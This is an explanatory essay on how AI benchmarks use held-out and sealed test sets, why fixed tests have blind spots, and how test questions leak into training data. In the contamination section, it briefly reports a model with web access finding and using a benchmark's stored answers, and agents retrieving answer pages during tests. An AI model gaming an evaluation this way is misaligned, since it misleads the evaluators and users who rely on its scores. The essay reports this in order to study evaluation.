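# Held-out test sets, sealed answer keys and the limits of AI benchmarks

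## What a held-out test set and a sealed answer key are

AI developers and outside evaluators test a system roughly as schools test pupils. They give it questions, compare its answers with answers written beforehand, and publish the share it got right. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that many groups use to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, similarly defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. A test that one company runs only on its own model is therefore not yet a benchmark.

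Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data. For a large language model, these include much of the public internet and much other material. Developers then try several versions or settings on further examples, called tuning data (also development or validation data), and keep whatever works best. A held-out test set consists of items used in neither step. They are held out because a system that has already seen a question with its answer can simply repeat the answer, and nobody could tell from its score whether it could answer new questions of the same kind.

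A test item is held out if the system did not learn from it, and sealed if developers and systems cannot see it. The test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are not sealed. Anyone can download them, so they stay held out only as long as researchers agree not to train on them. Sealing relies on restricted access instead of agreement, and it can cover the questions, the answers or both.

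### From a question to a score

One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* introduced it after language models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older and very popular test. A chemist who wants to contribute writes a question with a single definite answer and includes that answer. The organisers try the question on leading language models and reject it if the models get it right. Graduate-level reviewers send comments, then an organiser and an expert reviewer approve the final version. Once approved, the question becomes a test item and the chemist's answer becomes part of the answer key.

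(An answer key need not be a list. For programming tasks it is usually a set of small programs that run the submitted code and check what comes out. Either way, somebody fixed it before the test began.)

To run the test, an evaluator sends the model the question but not the key, usually over the internet through the developer's programming interface, or API. A grader then decides whether the model's response matches the key. For multiple choice, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare letters. For short answers, it is often another language model that compares the response with the key, so that "one half" can count as a match for "0.5". The evaluator records only a 1 or a 0 for each response, averages these scores, and posts the result on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems.

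The leaderboard score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the chemist, such as the wording of the instructions and whether the model may use a search engine. Agents, which are systems that take many steps and use tools, add more of these factors. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffolding (the software around the model) and the configuration of the sandbox in which it works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance for this whole routine in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST recommends automated benchmark evaluations especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but concedes that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

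### The guarantee and its conditions

A thousand questions can support a claim about the far larger set of questions people might ask a system, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand voters can support a claim about an electorate.

The claim needs an electorate, though. Call it the target distribution: the range of situations, with their frequencies, about which the score should be informative. A system's true accuracy *p* is the chance that it gets a random item from that distribution right. Draw *n* items independently and each behaves like a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability *p*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits how far the measured accuracy can stray from *p*:

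$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

*PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) spells out the remaining step. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error one is willing to run, and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. With 1,000 items the margin is 0.043, so the measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 100 items the margin is 13.6 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.4. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

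The formula includes no properties of the system, so the margin is the same whether the system has ten parameters or a trillion, and whether its developers built it on a sound theory or on none. I think held-out testing came to dominate the field mostly because evaluators don't need to understand the system they are testing.

This guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the system was fixed without regard to the test items. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) begins by fixing a classifier, and its errors on the items behave like independent coin tosses only once it is fixed. According to *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), the guarantee does not automatically carry over if the developer uses the same sample to build the system and to score it. The same paper gives a formula that covers this case by allowing for every classifier the developer might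 have picked. For a simple linear classifier with ten inputs and 1,000 examples, the formula puts the upper limit on the error rate about 76 percentage points above the measured rate, compared with 3.9 points for a classifier fixed in advance. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and the true gap would usually be far smaller, but nobody could work it out from the score. The condition also fails when test questions leak into the training data or when someone chooses among many systems by their scores on one test.

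The other condition is that the items come from the target distribution, which can easily shift, as MNIST shows. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, the training digits in the original NIST data came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split the mixture into a training set and a test set. A score on MNIST is therefore a good estimate of performance on that mixture. It doesn't estimate how well a program trained on the employees' digits would read the students', as a score on the original split did, or how well a program would read digits from US Postal Service envelopes, which turned out to be a fair bit harder.

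Language model benchmarks often have no population of questions to sample from. Experts write the questions that occur to them, and the organisers filter the result. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, therefore distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed list of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all potential questions similar to those on the list. Neither measure covers questions unlike those on the list. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, and the margins of error were wider for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

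"Correct" here means "marked correct". The formula bounds the difference between two rates of agreement with the answer key, one measured and one hypothetical. A mistaken grading rule would distort both.

### Secret content, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide what a test's makers can withhold into content and design. Content covers the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching responses to the key, and the method of combining item scores into one number. Design covers the construct, which is the ability or tendency the makers want to measure, and the evidence that scores track it. They advise hiding the content and publishing the design.

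The SAT, the American college admissions test, is their model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential and supervises the candidates, but it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different demographic groups. Somebody who has never seen a current question can still examine whether the scores are useful. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is similar. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that the companies can't see beforehand and often never see, then publishes error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the test's design as only moderate, since outsiders learn little about the specific tasks.

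Other benchmarks vary in how much they make public. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, including prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts, so anyone can audit it or train on it. SEAL, from the data company Scale AI, keeps its test sets private. Because Scale AI also supplies training data to model developers, outsiders have reason to want to inspect the tests more closely than they can. Chatbot Arena users type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous responses, so the questions are always changing. However, the formula that turns votes into rankings is public, and participants can optimise for it.

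Truong and colleagues classify the scoring rule as content, which should be hidden, but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be public. Face recognition testing suggests a compromise, in which the agency announces the type of error it counts but withholds the images. If the rule is kept entirely secret, outsiders can't catch its mistakes.

Questions are also harder to keep secret than answers. An SAT candidate remembers a few problems imperfectly, but a language model behind an API has to receive the full text of every question, and Truong and colleagues point out that its developer may log it. In the usual arrangement, the evaluator can keep the answer key secret because it never has to be sent to the model, but the secrecy of the questions depends partly on the developer's conduct. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the algorithm where the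 questions are kept, as NIST does with face recognition.

### From speech recognition to language models

Researchers were splitting their data long before anyone made an institution of it. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia, asked for a copy, received a package of punch cards, and used 40 writers for training and ten for testing. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this possibly the first train-test split. Bledsoe's error rate was about 60%. (The test part held 360 characters but only ten people's handwriting, so they were hardly 360 independent items.)

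Held-out testing became an institution in the 1980s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding speech recognition and wanted results it could compare. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, written by Pallett for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), set out the rules. About half of a large collection of recorded sentences was for training and the rest was for testing. The original plan called for 1,200 test sentences per type of system, but the participants settled for 100 because the computers took so long. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, so Pallett had to decide what counted as a word, treating "Hong Kong" as one and "Bering Strait" as two.

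Pallett also barred the laboratories from tuning their systems on the test material, with exceptions for demonstrating different methods. The exceptions were so broad that, according to the document, such use "constitutes training on test material". Although the recordings were new to the systems, the two participating laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon University and the research firm BBN, already had the full list of sentences from which the test sentences came, and some of the grammars in use had been fitted to that list.

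These exercises grew into what Raji and colleagues describe as the Common Task Framework, which consists of public training data, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their entries. Its main attraction turned out to be speed, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The format spread to other data through the UCI repository, which opened in 1987, and to face recognition in 1993. MNIST followed in 1998. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and in 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every rival by a wide margin. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first benchmark helped to bring on a long slump in AI funding, and ImageNet helped to end it. By then, researchers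 justified new methods mainly by beating the best previous score, a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), borrowing Hardt's phrase, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

Language models are still scored by a referee, but they no longer share a training set. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was followed by MMLU and then by Humanity's Last Exam, while developers gathered their own training data, in amounts too large for any referee to inspect. One response is to seal the test. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme called AITE, which tests submitted models on data that neither the public nor the developers can see. It opened with three tests and results from a single model. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST cautions that nobody should expect similar results on new data and tasks.

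Sealing a test can keep a system from learning the questions and answers in advance, but it does not improve their quality.

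## The argument that a fixed test carries its designers' blind spots

A test that nobody has leaked and nobody has trained on can still mislead people about a system. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A fixed test contains only situations that its designers thought of or knew how to sample.
2. It gives credit only for answers that its scoring rule recognises.
3. Neither the situations nor the rule changes in response to what a system does.
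4. AI systems come to do things that the designers did not foresee.

If all four premises are true, the test has blind spots, meaning that some of the things a system can do and some of the ways it fails do not affect its score. The argument also applies to a sealed test, because sealing limits who can read the questions, and none of the premises depends on that.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but its importance depends on how often answer keys mark good answers wrong. Premise 4 depends on whether AI systems make discoveries that nobody expected. Later sections examine both. The evidence below concerns premises 1 and 3, which are about what goes into a test and how it then stays fixed.

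### A worked example

Suppose people use an AI system for three tasks. Task A makes up 50% of use, B 40% and C 10%. The test's designers covered A and B well but never thought of C.

| System | Task A | Task B | Task C | Test score | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y | 92% | 92% | 20% | 92% | 84.8% |

Y's accuracy in use is 0.5 × 92 + 0.4 × 92 + 0.1 × 20 = 84.8. A buyer who relies on the test picks Y and gets a system that makes about 50% more errors than X.

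Adding more items of the same kind makes this worse, in a way. With 1,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points, so a careful evaluator would call Y's two-point lead inconclusive. With 100,000 items, the margin is 0.43 points, so the evaluator would accept the lead as real and be very confident in the wrong system. Stricter secrecy wouldn't help either, because neither system had seen the questions.

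In general, let *w* be the share of use that the test leaves out, *s* the accuracy on the part it covers and *u* the accuracy on the part it leaves out. Accuracy in use is then

$$a = (1-w)\,s + w\,u$$

and the test is silent about *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With *w* at 10%, Y's accuracy in use could lie anywhere between 82.8% and 92.8%, and X's anywhere between 81% and 91%. Each range is ten points wide however many items the designers add. For Y to be the better choice here, it would have to score above 72% on a task that nobody tested.

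### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into this problem long before AI researchers did, because they measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Y's test lacks what they call construct validity, a term that Cronbach and Meehl formalised in 1955 (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets.

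A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can measure something else. BBQ, a test of social bias, may have the second problem. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial model releases.

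Concern about construct validity in AI grew out of the habit of calling certain benchmarks "general". In 2021 Raji and colleagues compared such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that is said to hold everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. Their examples were ImageNet, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, which its creators presented as a test of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues argued that designers testing a general ability would have derived the tasks from a theory of that ability, but these tasks seemed to be whatever each team could easily get. The older speech recognition contests were much easier to design because their tasks only had to resemble speech recognition.

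That was a position paper resting mainly on two cases, both now historical. Bean and colleagues instead surveyed the literature. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. After checking a language model's judgement against human labels on 50 articles, they used it to cut the set to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those articles, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

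Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or concerned something with no clear definition. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matches with the answer key were at least part of the scoring in 81.3% and the only scoring method in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

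The figures on sampling bear on premise 1. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% took all their items from sources that happened to be available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a benchmark that borrows them can't measure how well a model handles large numbers. The benchmark inherits this omission from an exam designed for teenagers, even though nobody decided to leave large numbers out of an AI test.

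(Two reviewers read a random 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and everything after 2024. The percentages are better taken as rough sizes than as exact ones.)

### What designers leave out

Agents became prominent mostly after that review ended, and their tests have a similar problem. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match a sample of tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment.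 Management tasks are 88% digital, so an agent could in principle attempt most of them, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute these benchmarks' neglect of management and legal work to convenience: designers favour work with clear written instructions and results that a program can easily verify. This explanation connects the first two premises. If nobody can write a rule that recognises good management, designers tend to leave management tasks out of the test entirely, so the limits of the scoring rule also limit the test's content. A failure of imagination can't explain the neglect, because the designers know that managers and lawyers exist.

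The mismatch also appears when benchmarks are compared with what people ask AI for. This may be a better comparison than employment, since programmers may use AI more than managers do. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between users and language models. The benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, while the users wanted broader knowledge they could apply, and structured explanations. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) makes a similar criticism of public benchmarks in general. They concentrate on code, mathematics and factual recall, and mostly neglect tasks like adjusting the tone of a text or summarising a policy.

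Benchmarks can also have gaps within the areas they are supposed to cover. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Each feature gets a short label, such as "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". The researchers fed the questions from ten common benchmarks through a model and recorded which features became active. English Premier League football was among the best-covered topics, while 314 features never registered, including ones for an assistant explaining its limitations or saying why it needs more information. AGI Eval, a collection of reasoning tests, missed the feature for thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

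This method can find omissions without the designers having to think of them, so it weakens premise 1 somewhat. But it has a similar limit, since Bohacek and colleagues point out that it can't detect a gap if the model has no internal feature for the missing concept. The method also used another language model to pick out which of the missing concepts should have been in scope.

### Sampling from the world

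The natural objection to premise 1 is that designers can take tasks from real life, which includes many that no designer would have invented.

This is right up to a point, and it would fix the example above. A random sample of 1,000 real uses would include about 100 instances of task C, so Y's score would drop to around 85%, below X's, even if nobody on the team could say what task C was.

Someone still has to choose where to sample. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, is made from real bug reports rather than problems its designers imagined, but the reports come from twelve Python projects. Bohacek and colleagues' method flagged compilation and computer security as among the benchmark's most neglected subjects, and they note that none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. Of the 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, the broadest, GDPval, covers 47.8%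 of the work domains in their scheme, and all 43 together cover 56.5%. Some of the remaining work is physical, which few of these benchmarks include. The climate comparison also has a selection problem, because its questions between humans come only from Reddit, after the researchers found the public Twitter data too noisy.

Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails badly in one use out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. And any sample of real use reflects what people ask of existing systems, which may differ from what they will ask of more capable ones.

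So premise 1 holds, but in a weaker form than its wording might suggest. Someone who samples tasks from the world makes one decision about where to look, instead of a long series of guesses about which tasks matter. That is a big improvement, partly because outsiders can criticise one decision much more easily than thousands of hidden questions.

### Tests that stay the same

Premise 3, that the test does not change in response to what a system does, holds for agents too, though it may look false because the sandbox responds to what the agent does. If the agent deletes a file, the file is gone. But programmers wrote the sandbox's rules and the final check beforehand, so when an agent finds a new way to do damage, the test does not add a question about it.

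Benchmarks do change between versions, as designers retire questions, correct the answer keys and publish replacements. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list from a research group that tracks AI progress, has separate entries for old and new versions of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Premise 3 is therefore true of each version but not of a benchmark across versions. Designers can revise a test only after someone notices a problem, and Jiang and colleagues describe revision by hand as slow and costly. Their example of a test that stayed in use too long is RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily a model produces offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

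A fixed test has a different problem if the system changes after testing. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that tests before release can't show the upper limit of a system's abilities if the system gets better at a task by attempting it repeatedly. To look for this kind of improvement, Epoch has models play a long, strategic board game again and again. As of August 2026, the models were not bad at the game to begin with but had shown little or no improvement from practice, so the problem was still only a possibility.

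### What secrecy does in a simulation

If secrecy doesn't affect any of the four premises, making a test private should not reliably bring its scores closer to what users get. Nobody can run an experiment to check this on the real AI industry, but Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated one in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

Their model has six developers and 51 types of customer, along with investors, a regulator and the press. Each developer has a true level of each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each of thirteen benchmarks scores a weighted mixture of these. The developers can't see the weights, but they estimate them from their scores and direct their research accordingly. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark best matched.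 They calculated satisfaction from the developers' true abilities.

Switching from entirely public to entirely private tests narrowed that gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. These figures come from runs in which language models played the developers, investors and regulator. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine.

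The widening occurs because the simulation weights the six abilities a little differently in a private test than in its public counterpart. Clinical Reasoning mostly rewards knowledge, with a weight of 0.65. The benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the developers had become stronger at reasoning. The private version of Clinical Reasoning happened to shift some weight from knowledge to reasoning, which raised scores without making customers with medical needs any better off.

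Dave and colleagues also made the tests private while keeping the weights identical. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in between 40% and 70% of runs. Hiding the questions therefore had no consistent effect in the simulation, whereas changing what the test rewarded did.

This agrees with the argument, but it is weak support. The researchers set by hand which abilities each benchmark rewards, and used their own judgement to infer customers' needs from evidence about each profession. The results depend on those choices. With a different starting set of benchmarks, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, and when the researchers counted only customers who care a lot about safety, four of the thirteen results flipped. The simulation also treats leaked questions as one more difference in weights, so it can't isolate the benefit of preventing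 leaks through secrecy. Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses and say that it doesn't predict any real market.

### Whether untested abilities are predictable

The A/B/C example depends on a rather strange system, Y, which scores 92% on two tasks and 20% on the third. If real systems don't have such uneven scores, an evaluator could predict a system's score on task C from its scores on A and B, and the blind spot would do little harm. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because there is a lot of evidence that scores on different tasks rise together.

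Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They give each model *m* a single capability number *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

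Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

A single capability number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. Those scores had been used to fit the number, so a measure from elsewhere is a better check. Ho and colleagues used the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR, which are based on how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data to test.

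Epoch has since extended the scale to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. If the pattern also holds for untested abilities, a model that scores 92% on A and B will usually be decent at C.

Whether it extends depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores, but they imply very different results on task C. In the contingent world, developers may well not have worked on an ability that no test measures, so Y is the expected result.

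The evidence is mixed. Epoch's analysis found that one component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, much smaller component distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because this profile is so typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. This suggests the contingent world, though Epoch calls the evidence weak. Two other findings favour the deep world. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps undisclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they write large programs in obscure programming languages nearly as well as in popular ones. In August 2026 Epoch still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

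These correlations are also subject to a selection effect, because they cover only abilities that somebody thought worth testing, and developers watch those tests. The correlations are therefore poor evidence about abilities that nobody has thought of. Epoch suggests using an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The figure of 0.73 also partly reflects the mixture of old and new models, since a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

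The objection is weaker still for tests of failures and tendencies. Desai and colleagues found that capability tests rank models in much the same way even when their labels differ, as with "knowledge" and "reasoning" tests. Safety tests often disagree even when they share a label. Many of the correlations among tests of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), and among tests of bias, were close to zero or negative. A model's score on one refusal test may therefore do little to predict its score on another. Desai and colleagues caution that the tests are not necessarily bad, because such concepts may have several independent parts.

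They also found that a test's format predicted its agreement with other tests better than its subject did. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever their subject. Some of what looks like a common ability may therefore be an effect of the shared grading method.

An evaluator who has a model's scores on thirty capability tests can probably predict its score on another fairly well, as long as the new test is of a kind people tend to build. This reduces the blind spots that premise 1 implies for capabilities, but it reduces those for misbehavior much less.

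### Whether the argument is trivial

A sceptic could accept all of this and still not see it as a criticism of fixed tests. Every instrument has limits, and nobody faults a kitchen scale for being unable to weigh a lorry.

The bare conclusion, that some abilities and failures go unregistered, is indeed close to trivial. How much goes unregistered is an empirical matter, and the answer can reverse a decision. Take the same two systems and let task C make up only 1% of use. Y's accuracy in use is now 91.3% against X's 90%, so the test picked the right system and its blind spot was harmless. The ranking reverses once C makes up more than about 2.8% of use. (This treats all errors as equally bad. If a mistake on task C could kill someone, a much smaller share would matter.)

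People often don't know what an AI benchmark can measure. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), few benchmarks come with evidence that high scores correlate with good performance on real-world tasks, and most respondents in a survey of people who use and develop language models doubted that they do. These respondents found it hard to relate the benchmark questions to anything their customers needed.

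## How test questions reach the training data

Contamination occurs when test items, their answers or close variants appear in a system's training data, or in material it can reach during the test. Sealing is meant to prevent contamination, which is a separate problem from blind spots.

### Grades of contamination

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe a test question in which a historian asks which building hosted a meeting mentioned in a letter. The letter is dated October 4, 1955, and has a ZIP code in its letterhead. The right answer is that the meeting probably never happened, because the United States had no ZIP codes until 1963.

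Training data could spoil this question to different degrees:

- A web page has the question and the answer, word for word. The model can succeed by memory alone.
- A page has the question without the answer. The model has nothing to copy, unless the developer gets another model to write the missing answer.
- A page has a paraphrase or translation, such as the same puzzle in Spanish with a different date.
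- An article on forged documents mentions that a ZIP code gives away any letter dated before 1963. It doesn't quote the test, but it contains the one fact that the question turns on.

That article is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning material. A history of the US Postal Service would also contain the date, and nobody would want developers to remove it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. They searched for duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, using all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger first stage. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and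 for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same thing. Programmers often flatten lists, so any large collection of Python code would probably include such a function even if MBPP had never existed. The CodeForces figure is more worrying because competition problems are less likely to appear by coincidence.

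### Practice and cheating

Pupils prepare for exams with past papers, and developers do much the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained the model on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out the rule behind patterns in a grid. The test's organisers then measured a score of 94% on puzzles they keep private. The model scored 69% on ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no specific training. (ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so the difference doesn't measure what the practice was worth.)

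People disagree about what a model's score means after it has practised on published puzzles, though few object to the practice itself. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, with an equal gain on the half it had not practised. On TrueDetective, a related test, accuracy stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to a similar benchmark.

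The evidence that the gain stops there is weak. Random guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard for this model to show any improvement. When the researchers did the same with MBPP, accuracy on another programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model got better at programming.

A developer could also reply that shallow generalisation is good enough, because a system trained on every common task will work for customers whether or not it can handle uncommon ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim, but they want developers who adopt it to admit that they no longer keep training and test data separate. They also doubt that filling the gaps between familiar examples is the same as coping with unfamiliar ones.

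Much of this dispute depends on what someone uses the score to claim. A model that practised on MuSR-style questions is better at them, but the score becomes a problem when its developer cites it as evidence of reasoning in general.

### How the questions get out

Many questions are on the web before anyone puts them in a test. CharXiv's questions are about charts from scientific papers, and MMMU-Pro's draw on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that the training data contained most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs and a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images.

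SWE-bench has the same problem because the projects that supply its bug reports also publish the fixes in public code repositories. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the official fix. OpenAI has raised similar concerns about SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the tasks.

Developers sometimes put test items into the training data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages. Olmo's developers had been reporting the model's ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

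Papers and blog posts about a test can also leak it. The paper that introduced GIM explains the ZIP code question and gives its answer, so a crawler that collects the paper gets both. Most of the leaks for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, came from such public material, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. People also post models' answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that rephrased questions from the AIME mathematics competition, official solutions and model-written answers remained in the training data after the company tried to remove them.

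Private questions sent through a company's API can also end up in its training data if the company logs them. Patel and colleagues used services whose agreements rule out training on the data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, trusted that companies don't usually train on such data, but withheld a few finished problems from everyone as a precaution. Ordinary chats are riskier, since Anthropic trains on conversations from users who have opted in.

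Finally, a system with clean training data can look up the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents six sets of medical questions and checked what their web searches returned. They distinguished links related to the benchmark, pages with the question or its source text, and pages with both the question and the answer. Their main agent found a page with the answer for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, but for nearly a quarter of those in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied. It answered 97.5% of those MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 84.4% of the ones for which it found only links related to the benchmark.

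Wang and colleagues estimate the resulting inflation at up to 4 percentage points, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related link. This estimate is shaky because the agent found a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for two points at most. The comparison also assumes that the 77 questions are as hard as the full set. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on questions without such links, perhaps because it searches longer on difficult questions and so finds more of them.

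In 2026 a model with web access found and used a benchmark's stored answers.

### Defences and their weaknesses

Developers usually begin by searching their training data for the text of known tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs. It also removed documents if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences overlapped with a test (a token is a word or part of one). This kind of search often misses rephrased questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' published methods on the duplicates they had found. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.9%. Together, the methods caught 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

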